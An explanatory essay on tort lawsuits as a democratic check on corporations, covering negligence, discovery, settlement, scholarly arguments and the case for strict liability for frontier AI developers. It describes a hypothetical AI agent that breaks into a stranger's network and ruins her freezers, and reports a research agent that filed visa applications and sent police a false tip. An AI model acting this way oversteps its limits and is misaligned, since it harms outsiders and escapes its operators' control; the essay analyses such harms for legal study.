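# Tort lawsuits as a democratic check on powerful corporations, with attention to frontier AI developers

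## How a tort suit makes a company answer for harm

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Examples include defamation, careless driving that hurts a pedestrian, and a surgeon's amputation of the wrong leg. The injured person, not the state, starts the case. A successful suit usually ends in a payment to that person, or less often in an injunction, a court order to stop the harmful conduct. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges rather than legislatures developed most of its principles, case by case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), tort law has at least three purposes: to compensate people for wrongful injuries, to deter conduct that may cause harm, and to punish wrongdoers.

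Some scholars and lawyers also see tort suits as a democratic check on powerful corporations. An American court can force a company to hand over internal records and make its executives answer questions under oath, and a jury of ordinary citizens may then judge what the company did. Proponents argue that this check still works when legislatures and agencies are slow, poorly informed or too close to the industry they oversee. Some now apply the same argument to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The strength of the argument depends a good deal on how a suit proceeds in practice.

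In a hypothetical case, a California developer releases an AI agent, a model that can operate computers by itself. A user tells the agent to make money, and it breaks into the network of Ruth Calder, a fish wholesaler in Maine, to look for bank details. In the process it shuts down her freezers, and she loses stock and equipment worth $1.8 million. Calder never used the agent and has no contract with the developer, so she is a third-party claimant. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) uses a similar example to argue that existing tort law applies to AI developers.

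### What Calder has to prove

Her most likely claim is negligence, meaning harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. She must prove all four of its elements.

- **Duty.** The developer owed her a duty of care. Everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property, and it covers strangers whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk.
- **Breach.** The developer failed to take that care. The standard is objective. Ripstein, in *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, recounts the leading case, about a farmer whose hayrick caught fire and burned his neighbor's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his honest best and held him liable anyway. For an AI developer, a departure from the industry's own safety practices would be strong evidence of breach.
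- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between them was reasonably direct. Courts usually refuse to hold a defendant liable for injuries that nobody could have foreseen.
- **Damage.** Calder suffered an injury of a kind that the law recognizes. Spoiled fish and ruined compressors qualify. If the agent had only cost her some orders, she would have a harder time, because courts are reluctant to hear negligence claims over purely economic losses.

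She will probably have the most trouble proving causation. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, the victim of an AI-assisted theft may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which system. Even if a security firm traced the intrusion to this agent, the developer could still blame the user, or whoever wrote the software that connected the model to the internet.

Under strict liability, she would not have to prove the second element. The defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care, though the plaintiff must still prove causation and damage. The standard examples are storing explosives in a populated area and keeping wild animals. Courts class these as abnormally dangerous activities and rarely add others to the list.

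Under product liability, a product's maker or seller is liable for harm caused by a defect in it. Calder would have to show that the developer was in the business of selling such products, that this one was defective when sold, and that the defect caused her loss. In principle she need not prove carelessness, but according to van der Merwe and colleagues, the doctrine in practice mixes strict and negligence-like rules and varies from state to state. A court would also first have to decide whether an AI model is a product at all. When they wrote in 2024, there was little case law on this, and the most common answer was that software is not a product unless it comes inside a physical object.

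### Finding a lawyer and getting past the motion to dismiss

Calder cannot pay a law firm by the hour for several years, but American injury lawyers usually work for a contingency fee, which is a share of whatever the client recovers. The share is commonly about a third, so if Calder recovers the full $1.8 million, her lawyer would receive $600,000. If she loses, the lawyer receives no fee. The lawyer normally advances the cost of experts and court reporters. Each side in an American suit generally pays its own legal fees whoever wins, so Calder would not normally have to pay the developer's lawyers if she lost.

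This opens the courts to people without money, but it also means lawyers choose which harms reach a court. A lawyer who expects to spend $300,000 on computer-security experts will turn down a claim worth $50,000, however strong it is, unless it can be combined with many similar claims.

The suit begins when Calder's lawyer files a complaint, which sets out the harm, how the developer caused it and what Calder wants the court to order. The court charges a filing fee but can waive it for a plaintiff who cannot pay. Calder can use a federal court because she and the developer come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake, though state tort law will still govern her claim. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, complaints and nearly all related filings are open to the public through an online system called PACER. The public can therefore read her accusations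 at once, before the developer has revealed anything.

The developer has 21 days to respond, and it will probably file a motion to dismiss. A judge decides this motion without a jury, assuming that the facts in the complaint are true and asking whether they would entitle Calder to anything. Two Supreme Court decisions, *Twombly* (2007) and *Iqbal* (2009), require the claim to be "plausible". *Motions to Dismiss for Failure to State a Claim After Iqbal* (Cecil, Cort and colleagues, 2011) examines the effects of this change in the federal courts. The developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen that an agent would hack a fish wholesaler. Calder might answer that AI companies have themselves warned of this kind of behavior. Foreseeability is a flexible standard, and judges in two states could well rule differently on the same facts.

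The plausibility requirement means she has to describe the developer's carelessness convincingly before she has any right to see the company's files, which hold the best evidence of it. Discovery normally starts only after the two sides meet to plan it, and judges often put it on hold while a motion to dismiss is pending. Until discovery starts, she depends on what is already available outside the company: the security firm's report, the developer's published safety documents, news stories, and perhaps a former employee who is willing to talk. If she loses the motion, the company will have paid some legal fees and disclosed nothing.

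### What discovery can reach

If the judge denies the motion, the parties move to discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Within 14 days of the planning conference, each side must, without being asked, name the witnesses and describe the documents it may use to support its own case, and produce any insurance policy that might cover a judgment. Neither side has to volunteer documents that hurt its own case, so Calder has to request those from the other side.

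*Discovery* (2016), a guide for people without lawyers from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, explains the main tools. Document requests cover emails, drawings, data and physical objects, and the other side has 30 days to respond in writing. Calder can also subpoena outsiders, such as the cloud company that hosted the agent. Interrogatories are written questions that a party must answer under oath after searching its own records, with a limit of 25 per party unless the judge allows more. In a deposition, a lawyer questions a witness in person and under oath while a court reporter takes down every word. Each side gets ten depositions of up to seven hours. A witness who objects to a question generally still has to answer it, except to protect a privilege or where the judge has already ruled the question out. A party can also ask its opponent to admit specific facts,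 and failing to respond within 30 days counts as an admission.

The outer limit comes from Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(1), which the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* reproduces in full. A party may obtain any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defense and "proportional to the needs of the case". To judge proportionality the court weighs six things:

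- the importance of the issues at stake;
- the amount of money in dispute;
- each side's access to the relevant information;
- each side's resources;
- how much the discovery would help to resolve the issues;
- whether its burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit.

The material need not be admissible at trial.

Relevance depends on what Calder has to prove. She must show breach, so she can ask for the developer's pre-release tests of the agent, engineers' messages about the results, and records of earlier break-ins. She probably cannot get the safety file of every model the company ever trained. On proportionality, the third and fourth factors favor her, since the developer holds nearly all the information and most of the money. The sum in dispute favors the developer, because a judge may well find that a $1.8 million claim does not justify searching five years of company email. The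 judge might have decided otherwise if a thousand people had been hurt.

Calder cannot get communications in which the developer sought legal advice from its lawyers, because they are privileged. If the company investigated the freezer incident because it expected a lawsuit, she can get the resulting documents only by showing that she has a substantial need for them and no other reasonable way to get the equivalent. The company must tell her what it is withholding, in enough detail for her to contest the claim of protection. It can also decline to search data that would be unduly costly to retrieve, but it must prove the cost if she objects.

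Calder pays little to request documents. The developer, as a rule, pays its own lawyers and engineers to find, review and produce them. The side that takes a deposition pays for it. In 2016 the New York court estimated that a four-hour session with a court reporter cost about $1,000, not counting any lawyer's time. Hiring experts costs far more.

At this point Calder's lawyers may know more about the agent's testing than any official does, but the public knows no more than before. The parties do not file discovery material with the court unless the judge requires it, journalists have no right to attend depositions, and a protective order often forbids the parties from sharing what they obtain.

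Most other countries allow far less pretrial discovery than the United States. In Germany and France, judges lead the gathering of evidence, and a party who wants an opponent's document usually has to identify it fairly precisely. A plaintiff who does not already know which test report to ask for would probably never see it. English courts order parties to disclose documents, but lawyers there do not routinely question the other side's witnesses under oath before trial.

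### Summary judgment, settlement and verdict

After discovery, the developer will usually move for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide the case without a trial. The judge grants the motion if the parties have no genuine dispute over any material fact. *The Summary Judgment Framework* (Gómez-Arostegui, 2025) defines a material fact as one that could affect the outcome. Suppose an internal message shows that engineers saw the agent break into a test network a month before release, and the developer replies that it fixed the fault. A jury must decide whether the fix was adequate, so the judge denies the motion. In arguing the motion, both sides file briefs with their best evidence attached. Unless the judge seals these filings, this is often the first time outsiders can read the company's internal documents.

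Most cases never reach a jury. Federal courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and 1,681 of them, or 0.4%, reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. Excluding one personal-injury category with 162,125 cases and 115 trials raises the rate to only about 0.6%. The overall rate was 4.3% in 1990, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. State courts hear most tort cases. The Center for Justice & Democracy's *How Low Can They Go?* (2025), a compilation by a consumer group, found that juries resolved between 0% and 2.3% of tort cases in 2024 in the 16 states and two territories with usable data.

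Some of the others end without a settlement, since some plaintiffs give up and judges throw out many claims. In *Let's Stop Spreading Rumors About Settlement and Litigation*, Barkai and Kent checked the common claim that 95% of cases settle against 4,000 case records from Hawaii's courts. They found a settlement rate of 88% for torts and closer to 50% for most other civil cases. Their data cover only one small state in 1996 and 2007, and Eisenberg and Lanvers (2009) showed in *What is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?* that the rate also depends on what counts as a settlement. Still, most tort suits seem to end in settlement.

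Both sides have reason to settle, because a trial is expensive and slow and neither can be sure of the result. If Calder thinks she has a 60% chance of winning $1.8 million, her claim is worth about $1.08 million to her before costs. If the developer sees the same odds and expects to spend another $500,000 on trial, it does better by settling for anything up to about $1.58 million. Any settlement between those two figures suits them both. Her lawyer, who has been paying the bills, may also want to settle. Discovery and the judge's rulings encourage settlement too, because they bring the two sides' estimates closer together. *The Visible Trial*, a law review article, describes litigation as "primarily about educating parties rather than about trying cases".

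The developer can also pay the victim to settle and keep quiet. The settlement amount, the other terms and some of the evidence often stay private. No court rules on whether the developer was careless, so the case sets no precedent for the next victim to rely on.

If the case goes to trial in federal court, a jury of six to twelve people hears it. Calder must persuade them that her account is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Their verdict must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise. The jurors decide whether the developer's precautions were reasonable and how much it owes. For especially bad conduct, such as knowingly releasing an agent that breaks into networks, they may also award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish and deter. Statutes and the Constitution limit the amount. In common-law countries outside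 the United States, Ripstein notes, a judge usually decides tort cases alone, and punitive damages are very rare.

### Attorney general actions and agency investigations

Calder's suit is one of three legal tools now in use against AI companies, and news reports often confuse them. The second is a consumer-protection action by a state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, whom voters elect in 43 states. The attorney general sues in the state's name, typically under a statute against unfair or deceptive business practices, and might allege that the developer advertised the agent as safe while knowing it was not. The state usually does not have to prove that any particular person suffered harm. It can seek an injunction, refunds for customers, and civil penalties that go to the state. Calder might get nothing, because she bought nothing from the developer. Attorneys general can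 also demand documents before they sue, so unlike Calder, they do not have to describe the evidence before seeing it. The two tools overlap somewhat, since states sometimes bring tort claims too, particularly for public nuisance.

An agency can investigate a company without an injured plaintiff or a complaint in court. For example, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, can order a company to produce documents and testimony when it suspects a violation. The powers the legislature gave an agency, and its staff and budget, limit what it can do. Most investigations are confidential, and they may end in a lawsuit, a negotiated order or nothing, sometimes without any public explanation.

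The three also differ in who can end the case. An attorney general can drop a case after an election, and an agency can close a file when its leadership changes, but neither can drop Calder's suit. She needs no official's permission to sue, and as long as she has a plausible claim and a lawyer willing to cover the cost, she can press for the developer's records herself. She can also accept a settlement, and the records may then stay with the developer.

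## The case that lawsuits hold companies to account democratically

Some legal scholars regard the power to sue without an official's permission as a democratic power in its own right. The law professor Alexandra Lahav makes the broadest version of this argument in *In praise of litigation* (2017), an article that condenses her book of the same title. She argues that litigation contributes to a democracy by enforcing the law, increasing transparency, letting people participate in self-government, and promoting social equality.

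A rule against careless conduct does little good if nobody enforces it, and a private plaintiff can do so without waiting for a prosecutor or an agency. If Calder wins, the developer pays for her freezers. Her suit might also have effects beyond the two parties because, as Lahav noted in *The Roles of Litigation in American Democracy* (2016), other people use what a lawsuit reveals to enforce or change existing regulations.

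Democratic accountability depends on transparency. Lahav argues that regulators and ordinary people make better decisions when they have the information that lawsuits reveal. *How Litigation Advances Our Democracy*, a summary of her book by the Impact Fund, a nonprofit that makes grants for lawsuits, credits litigation with exposing the dangers of opioids, e-cigarettes, talcum powder and asbestos.

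Citizens participate as plaintiffs, who decide what to accuse a company of, and as jurors, who decide whether the accusation holds. Jury service in these cases has become rare because so few now reach trial. For Lahav, equality means that both sides have the same opportunity to speak and be heard. Calder's lawyer can question the developer's head of safety under oath. Unlike a lobbyist meeting privately with a regulator, each side has to give reasons and evidence that the other can attack.

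Lahav thinks these four values justify the time and money that lawsuits consume. Many judges disagree. She quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote in 2015 that civil litigation had in many cases become "too expensive, time-consuming and contentious". But the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, studied thousands of closed cases in 2009 and found that the median cost of discovery was 1.6% of the stakes for plaintiffs and 3.3% for defendants, according to a review on Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship. On a $1.8 million claim, that would be about $29,000 for the plaintiff and $59,000 for the defendant. We can infer little from these medians, however, about the largest suits against the largest companies, which matter most to this argument.

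Lahav does not settle how people who cannot afford a lawyer can participate, or how far a court should correct for one side's greater resources. She also accepts that forced disclosure can do harm, including to reputations and even to national security.

Several other scholars of civil procedure hold similar views. Shapiro (2024), in *Democracy, Civil Litigation, and the Nature of Non-Representative Institutions*, criticizes them for using the word "democracy" to cover too many different values, but he documents how common the position has become. He quotes Judith Resnik, who says adjudication can be "a kind of democratic practice", and Stephen Burbank and Stephen Subrin, who think litigation and democracy can be "mutually reinforcing".

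### Making a powerful party answer

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the sociologist Dan Ryan focus on one part of this, the citizen's power to demand an answer. *Democracy, Courts and the Information Order* (Hadfield and Ryan, 2013) starts from Ryan's observation that the rules about who must tell whom what reflect rank. Children have to tell their parents where they have been, but parents don't have to tell their children. Employees report to their bosses, who share what they please. Friends, as equals, keep each other informed and apologize when they forget.

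A large company ordinarily owes a stranger no explanation. If Calder wrote to the developer asking what its agent had done to her network, she might get a form letter. Once her suit reaches discovery, she and the developer have to answer each other's questions. Hadfield and Ryan write that in discovery the "empirically unequal meet as abstract equals". They think people need experiences like this to keep seeing themselves as equal citizens.

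The evidence comes from interviews and surveys of families who lost someone in the attacks of September 11, 2001. The government set up a compensation fund, and nearly all the families accepted its money, which meant giving up the right to sue. According to the Jotwell review, people who had taken the money regretted losing the chance to learn more about what had happened and to get answers from those they held responsible. Yet the fund had required them to hand over much personal and financial information. In a lawsuit, a bereaved housewife from New Jersey and the chief security officer of American Airlines would have had the same duty to answer questions.

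These families had suffered in a national atrocity, so their feelings may not tell us much about what a wholesaler with a warehouse of spoiled fish would want. But the interviews suggest that some injured people want an explanation as well as money, and that a compensation scheme can leave them without one.

This version of the democratic argument does not require the public to learn anything. If a protective order keeps the developer's files secret, Calder has still had her answer. The argument is more vulnerable to arbitration, in which a hired arbitrator decides the dispute in private, often with much less exchange of information. Resnik treats the spread of such procedures as a threat to courts' democratic role in *Reinventing Courts as Democratic Institutions*. Calder never agreed to any terms of service, so she can still sue in court, but the user who started the agent may have given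 up that right by agreeing to them.

The argument may also overstate how much people's sense of equality depends on discovery. German and French litigants can demand far less evidence from their opponents than American ones can, yet it is hard to believe that they feel much less like equal citizens as a result. Discovery is probably one of several ways to provide the experience that Hadfield and Ryan describe.

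### Why a plaintiff may learn what an agency does not

In *When All Else Fails*, Wendy Wagner (2006), a law professor at the University of Texas, makes the narrower and more practical argument that regulators are not always better than courts at keeping risky products safe. Most academics and most of the public assume that they are. Wagner is answering critics of "regulation by litigation" such as Richard Epstein and Peter Schuck.

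Wagner first argues that a manufacturer has the best idea of what might go wrong with its product, and which tests would show it, because it designed the product. After the launch, it also receives customers' complaints and reports of workers' exposure. In a later essay honoring the torts scholar Marshall Shapo, she adds that the manufacturer can usually deal with a risk most cheaply, because it can change a design before the product goes on sale and recover the cost of testing through the price.

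A manufacturer often has little to gain from researching the safety of its own product, and may benefit from keeping quiet about the risks. Safety research is expensive and slow, and may be inconclusive. Customers cannot tell rigorous testing from marketing, so they will not pay more for a well-tested product, and lenders and insurers also find the testing expensive to check. A company that does the research anyway may launch later, charge more and produce evidence that plaintiffs can use against it. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) describes how companies, particularly in biomedicine, have controlled the research on their own products so that victims could not show what had injured them. Wagner argues that this can cost a company less than giving up a profitable but harmful activity.

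*The Omniscient Agency Myth* (Mendelson, 2008) argues that regulators can address only the problems they already know about. They are also less able than manufacturers to anticipate new ones. Wagner's essay gives several examples of missing information. When the Environmental Protection Agency asked nanotechnology companies to volunteer safety data, it got very little. American companies sell more than 40,000 chemicals, and over 10,000 of them have almost no safety data. Trade-secret claims prevent independent researchers from learning even the names of thousands of these chemicals.

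An injured plaintiff has a stronger reason to investigate than an agency official does. Calder and her lawyer both have money at stake, discovery lets them demand the developer's records, and a judge can punish the developer for hiding evidence. Some agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, have comparable powers, so the plaintiff's advantage is mostly motive and focus, since her lawyer is investigating one product and an official may have hundreds to watch.

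Wagner thinks tort law can work better than regulation when a manufacturer is concealing the information needed to judge its product's safety. A regulator then lacks that information, while a plaintiff's lawyer may be able to get the manufacturer's files. Wagner does not claim that tort law works better in general.

She also thinks tort suits work much better for acute harms than for slow ones. If a cleaning product burns someone's hands, the victim knows at once what did it, and many plaintiffs have won such cases. But the victim of a chemical that causes cancer twenty years later needs scientific studies to prove causation, and the manufacturer may have made sure nobody did them.

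Discovery cannot turn up studies that were never done. In *The Knowledge Remedy* (2020), Lahav argues that plaintiffs cannot afford such studies and that defendants often have an interest in not doing them. According to a second Jotwell review, she proposes that in some toxic-injury cases the court should order the defendant to pay for independent research into whether its substance can cause the plaintiff's kind of injury. Wagner builds on this idea and wants liability rules that make companies disclose what they know and investigate what they have deliberately left unknown.

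Calder's harm is acute, since her freezers failed on a particular night, so her suit is of the kind Wagner considers more promising. But suppose one developer tested its agent thoroughly and recorded several break-ins, while a competitor ran no tests. Discovery would produce damaging documents from the careful tester and almost nothing from its competitor. A jury could treat the failure to test as careless in itself, which would reduce the competitor's advantage but might not remove it.

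### Regulatory capture

An agency may also have all the information it needs and still favor the industry it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler gave the theory its best-known form in 1971, and defenders of tort law have since used it.

According to the theory, companies have more reason to lobby than the public does. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $200 million each and save 100 million people $20 each. Its benefits would be $2 billion and its costs $1 billion, so the public should want it. But each company could sensibly spend millions to stop it, while hardly anyone will give up an afternoon to support it for $20. The agency therefore hears mostly from the companies. It may also depend on their data and recruit their former engineers, and some of its officials may hope to work for them later.

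Legislators, who set the agency's budget and powers, face similar pressures. In the related theory of public choice, which treats politicians as self-interested, they favor the groups that are "richest, most cohesive, and most vitally affected", as The American Prospect (1991) put it in an article skeptical of the theory. Its author thought that public choice offered no persuasive general case against active government. Many economists of the Chicago school took capture as a reason to regulate less. Defenders of tort law take it as a reason to keep a check that industry finds harder to influence, and there are several reasons why courts might provide one:

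- **Lawyers.** A contingency fee gives a lawyer a large personal stake in somebody else's injury. If the lawyer can combine many $20 losses into one class action, at least one person on the public's side has as much reason to fight as the companies do.
- **Jurors.** Nobody knows who the jurors will be until the trial is about to start, so a company cannot cultivate them in advance. They decide one case and go home, and few of them are hoping for a job in the industry.
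- **Judges.** Most judges hear cases of every kind and do not spend their careers with one industry. An industry that wins over the head of an agency may change policy for the whole country, whereas a sympathetic trial judge can decide only the cases in one courtroom.
- **Plaintiffs.** Anyone with a plausible claim can sue. A company may persuade one victim to drop a case, but it cannot be sure that the next will agree.

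The point about jurors seems the strongest, although few cases reach them. Judges are more open to influence than this account implies, because many states elect them and both businesses and plaintiffs' lawyers contribute to their campaigns. A company can also legally pay a plaintiff to settle. Above all, an industry with enough influence over a legislature can get it to change tort law by capping damages or barring some kinds of suit. Even the law professor Michael Rustad, among the strongest advocates of tort law as a check on corporations, claims only that it keeps "some independence" where corporations dominate legislatures and agencies (*Torts as Public Wrongs*, 2011).

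### Guarding the public or redressing a private wrong

Koenig and Rustad (2001), in *In Defense of Tort Law*, argue that without legal remedies corporations would face no penalty for putting profits above public health and safety. This is an exaggeration, since agencies can fine companies and customers sometimes abandon them. But their emphasis on punitive damages is easy to understand, because compensation alone may not deter a company. Suppose a company could fix a dangerous fault for $50 million and expects to pay $30 million in compensation if it does nothing. It saves $20 million by leaving the fault alone, unless it also expects to pay more than $20 million in punitive damages. Koenig and Rustad call the area where tort law and criminal law overlap in this way "crimtorts".

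They also argue that limits on lawsuits hurt some groups more than others. Medical products, for example, injure women more often than men, so limiting damages in those cases takes more from women. In his 2011 article, Rustad calls tort law a "consumer watchdog" that people need because legislatures and expert regulators too often fail to protect them.

John Goldberg, a torts scholar, thinks this defense helps those who want to cut back tort law. In a passage Rustad quotes, Goldberg objects that it turns judges and juries into "unappointed corporate ombudsmen". If tort law is just another way to regulate companies, elected legislators and expert agencies have a better claim to do it and can reasonably take over from the courts. Rustad replies that Goldberg's own theory is "tort reform in disguise". He argues that a judge who sees only a private quarrel will be slower to recognize new kinds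 of claim and quicker to defer to the legislature. That could hurt Calder, whose claim is new in several ways.

Goldberg (2005), in *The Constitutional Status of Tort Law*, argues instead that the state owes its citizens a means of redress. He traces the idea to English jurists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, including Coke, Locke and Blackstone, and locates it in the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. In his view, Americans have a right to a body of law that lets them seek redress from those who have wronged them, but not to any particular rule. The legislature may revise tort law, or even replace it with some other law of redress, but there are limits on how it may do so.

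Goldberg proposes that a court reviewing a limit on lawsuits should consider what kind of interest and wrongdoing the tort concerns, how far the limit interferes with the victim's ability to respond, and how the legislature justifies it. One of his examples is a Virginia statute that capped damages for medical malpractice. Under the cap, a patient whose injuries would require $10 million of lifetime care could recover less than $2 million. Goldberg thinks a court could reasonably strike down the cap, but that many milder reforms would survive.

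Courts have not generally accepted such a federal right. They upheld the Virginia cap, and Goldberg acknowledges that his view runs against conventional academic opinion. Plaintiffs have done better under state constitutions. Goldberg cites a count by the lawyers Victor Schwartz and Leah Lorber, who found that between 1983 and 2001 courts struck down limits on tort suits in 82 decisions and upheld them in 140.

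Goldberg's theory strongly supports Calder's right to sue, but it provides little support for using her suit to regulate the AI industry. He says his constitutional argument does not apply to tort law understood as indirect punishment or deterrence on the public's behalf. He allows only that a law of redress may sometimes have the effect of "bringing powerful malefactors to heel".

### What the Supreme Court accepted in *Wyeth v. Levine*

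In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court adopted part of the argument about information. Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan by the IV-push method and it entered an artery. A Vermont jury found that the manufacturer, Wyeth, should have warned more strongly against this method. Wyeth argued that federal law preempted, or displaced, Levine's state claim because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug's label. The Court rejected this defense by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Wyeth v. Levine* page.

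Justice John Paul Stevens's majority opinion shares much of Wagner's reasoning. Stevens argued that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that manufacturers knew more about their own drugs, especially after the drugs reached the market. He cited a 1955 complaint by an advisory committee about the agency's budget and staff, and three studies from 2006 and 2007 that reached similar conclusions. State tort suits, he wrote, "uncover unknown drug hazards" and give manufacturers a reason to disclose risks promptly. He added that the prospect of compensation may encourage injured people to come forward with information. In a footnote he cited *Bates* (2005), in which the Court had said that suits can serve "as a catalyst" for a manufacturer or agency to revise a label.

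The passage shows that a majority of the Court accepted this part of the argument, but it is weak evidence that the argument is true. Stevens was explaining why Congress had left room for state suits, and he did not estimate how many hazards they had uncovered. Phenergan's label already warned about injection into an artery, and the parties disagreed about whether the warning was strong enough, so Levine's own case was not one that uncovered a hazard. Justice Stephen Breyer, who joined the majority, wrote that tort law would "sometimes" help the FDA in this way. Stevens also acknowledged that some state claims might well frustrate Congress's objectives.

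Congress can close off this route. In 1976 it passed a law regulating medical devices that expressly displaced some state requirements, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court relied on that provision to block some suits over devices. Mendelson points out that lawsuits over the Dalkon Shield, a faulty contraceptive device, had led Congress to regulate devices.

### The factual claims behind the argument

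Whether lawsuits really work as a democratic check depends largely on five claims that evidence could support or undermine:

1. Companies hold important information about their products' risks that agencies lack. If the agency already knows, or the company never investigated, discovery will add little.
2. Injured people can find a lawyer and get past a motion to dismiss, so that they reach discovery at all.
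3. What they find reaches people who can use it. Regulators, voters and other victims learn nothing from documents that stay under a protective order.
4. Companies become more careful because of lawsuits. They might instead buy insurance, settle quietly or stop putting their worries in writing.
5. Industries have less influence over courts than over agencies, and legislatures leave injured people reasonably free to sue.

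Some versions of the argument don't need all five. Hadfield and Ryan mainly need the second, because they value the answer the plaintiff gets. Goldberg could accept that lawsuits never make anyone safer and still insist that the state owes Calder a way to seek redress. Lahav's claim about transparency and the Supreme Court's claim about drug hazards would be seriously weakened if discovery rarely found anything new or if the findings rarely became known outside the case.

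## The case for strict liability for frontier AI developers

The democratic arguments for tort suits mostly concern who can demand an answer from a company and what other people learn from that answer. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, focuses more on what the company expects to pay. He argues that if an AI developer knew it would have to pay for whatever harm its models did, it would have good reason to make them safe without an official telling it how. Negligence law does not create that expectation, so Weil wants courts or legislatures to hold frontier AI developers strictly liable and to add punitive damages for catastrophes that a model risked but did not cause.

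Weil has argued for strict liability since 2024, and more people have recently taken up the idea. In the Fortune column *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) connects the new interest to a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. In one, an Anthropic research agent tried to fill in State Department visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither action had much effect, but both involved outsiders who had no dealings with the agent.

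### Risks that fall on outsiders

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) starts from the idea of a negative externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no part in it. The developer earns revenue and its customer saves labor when the agent works, but Calder bears the loss when it wrecks her freezers. The developer has little financial reason to prevent losses like hers unless the law makes it pay for them.

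Customers can partly protect themselves by switching to a safer competitor or giving up agents, but Calder, who is not a customer, has neither option. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) argues that developers will therefore spend too little on safety measures that protect strangers.

A tax could also make developers pay, but Weil, who used to advocate carbon taxes, thinks one would work badly for AI. A tax suits carbon dioxide because a ton does the same damage whoever emits it, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. Two AI models of the same size, however, may differ enormously in how dangerous they are, so a tax on size would charge a careful developer as much as a reckless one. And when AI injures somebody, a specific system usually did it, so the victim has someone to sue. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he describes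 liability as a "misalignment tax", which a developer can reduce by building systems that do what people intend.

Weil may be too optimistic about tracing harms to their source, since Calder may well never find out whose agent broke in. Some harms also have no plaintiff. Weil accepts that nobody could sue over AI-generated election misinformation, or over a lab that pushed a competitor into a careless release by publishing its model.

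### What negligence leaves out

To prove breach, Calder must name a reasonable precaution that the developer skipped and show that it would have prevented her loss. Weil thinks courts interpret "reasonable precaution" narrowly. If the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether a smaller car would have done. He expects judges to treat AI the same way, asking whether the developer used established safety techniques but not whether it should have delayed releasing the system or not built it at all.

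In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil describes a developer that does all the standard training, testing and evaluation before it releases a model. Someone then gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably owe nothing, even if its own engineers had expected the safeguards to fail. Calder has the same problem. If the developer ran every test its competitors run, her lawyer has to find some other known technique that would have stopped the break-in, and there may not be one.

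In a 2024 letter about a California safety bill, Anthropic called AI safety a "nascent field" in which best practices are still a matter of original research, and proposed that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan had fallen short of best practice. Weil replies that if best practices are still experimental, a developer can follow all of them and still release something dangerous. Negligence law also gives developers little reason to invent better ones. Even van der Merwe and colleagues, who are more cautious about strict liability, accept that it has an advantage on this point.

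Product liability would not help Calder much, because she would still have to identify a safer design. Weil explains on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Liability for AI Harms*) that the relevant defect in an AI model would usually lie in its design, and that courts then ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury.

Weil probably understates how much negligence law can cover. If engineers saw the agent break into a test network and the company released it anyway, a jury could well find the company careless, because the release looks more like driving with bad brakes than like choosing an SUV. His argument is stronger when the developer knew only that its methods were unreliable in general.

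### The test for an abnormally dangerous activity

A court can impose strict liability without a new statute if it classes an activity as abnormally dangerous. The usual tests come from the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Courts don't have to follow them but often do. Section 520 of the Restatement (Second), which Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, quotes in full, lists six factors:

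- a high degree of risk to people, land or belongings;
- the likelihood that any harm will be great;
- the inability of reasonable care to eliminate the risk;
- how uncommon the activity is;
- how unsuitable the place is for it;
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Maine's highest court adopted this approach in *Dyer v. Maine Drilling*, a blasting case reproduced on Open Casebook. Calder could rely on it if Maine law governs her claim. In *Arlington Forest Associates v. Exxon Corp.* (1991), a federal court in Virginia quoted the usual rationale, that the law tolerates such an activity but requires the company to "pay its way".

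Section 20 of the newer Restatement (Third) sets only two conditions, both required. According to Lewis & Clark Law School's course materials, the activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage". Under either Restatement, the judge, not the jury, decides whether the activity qualifies.

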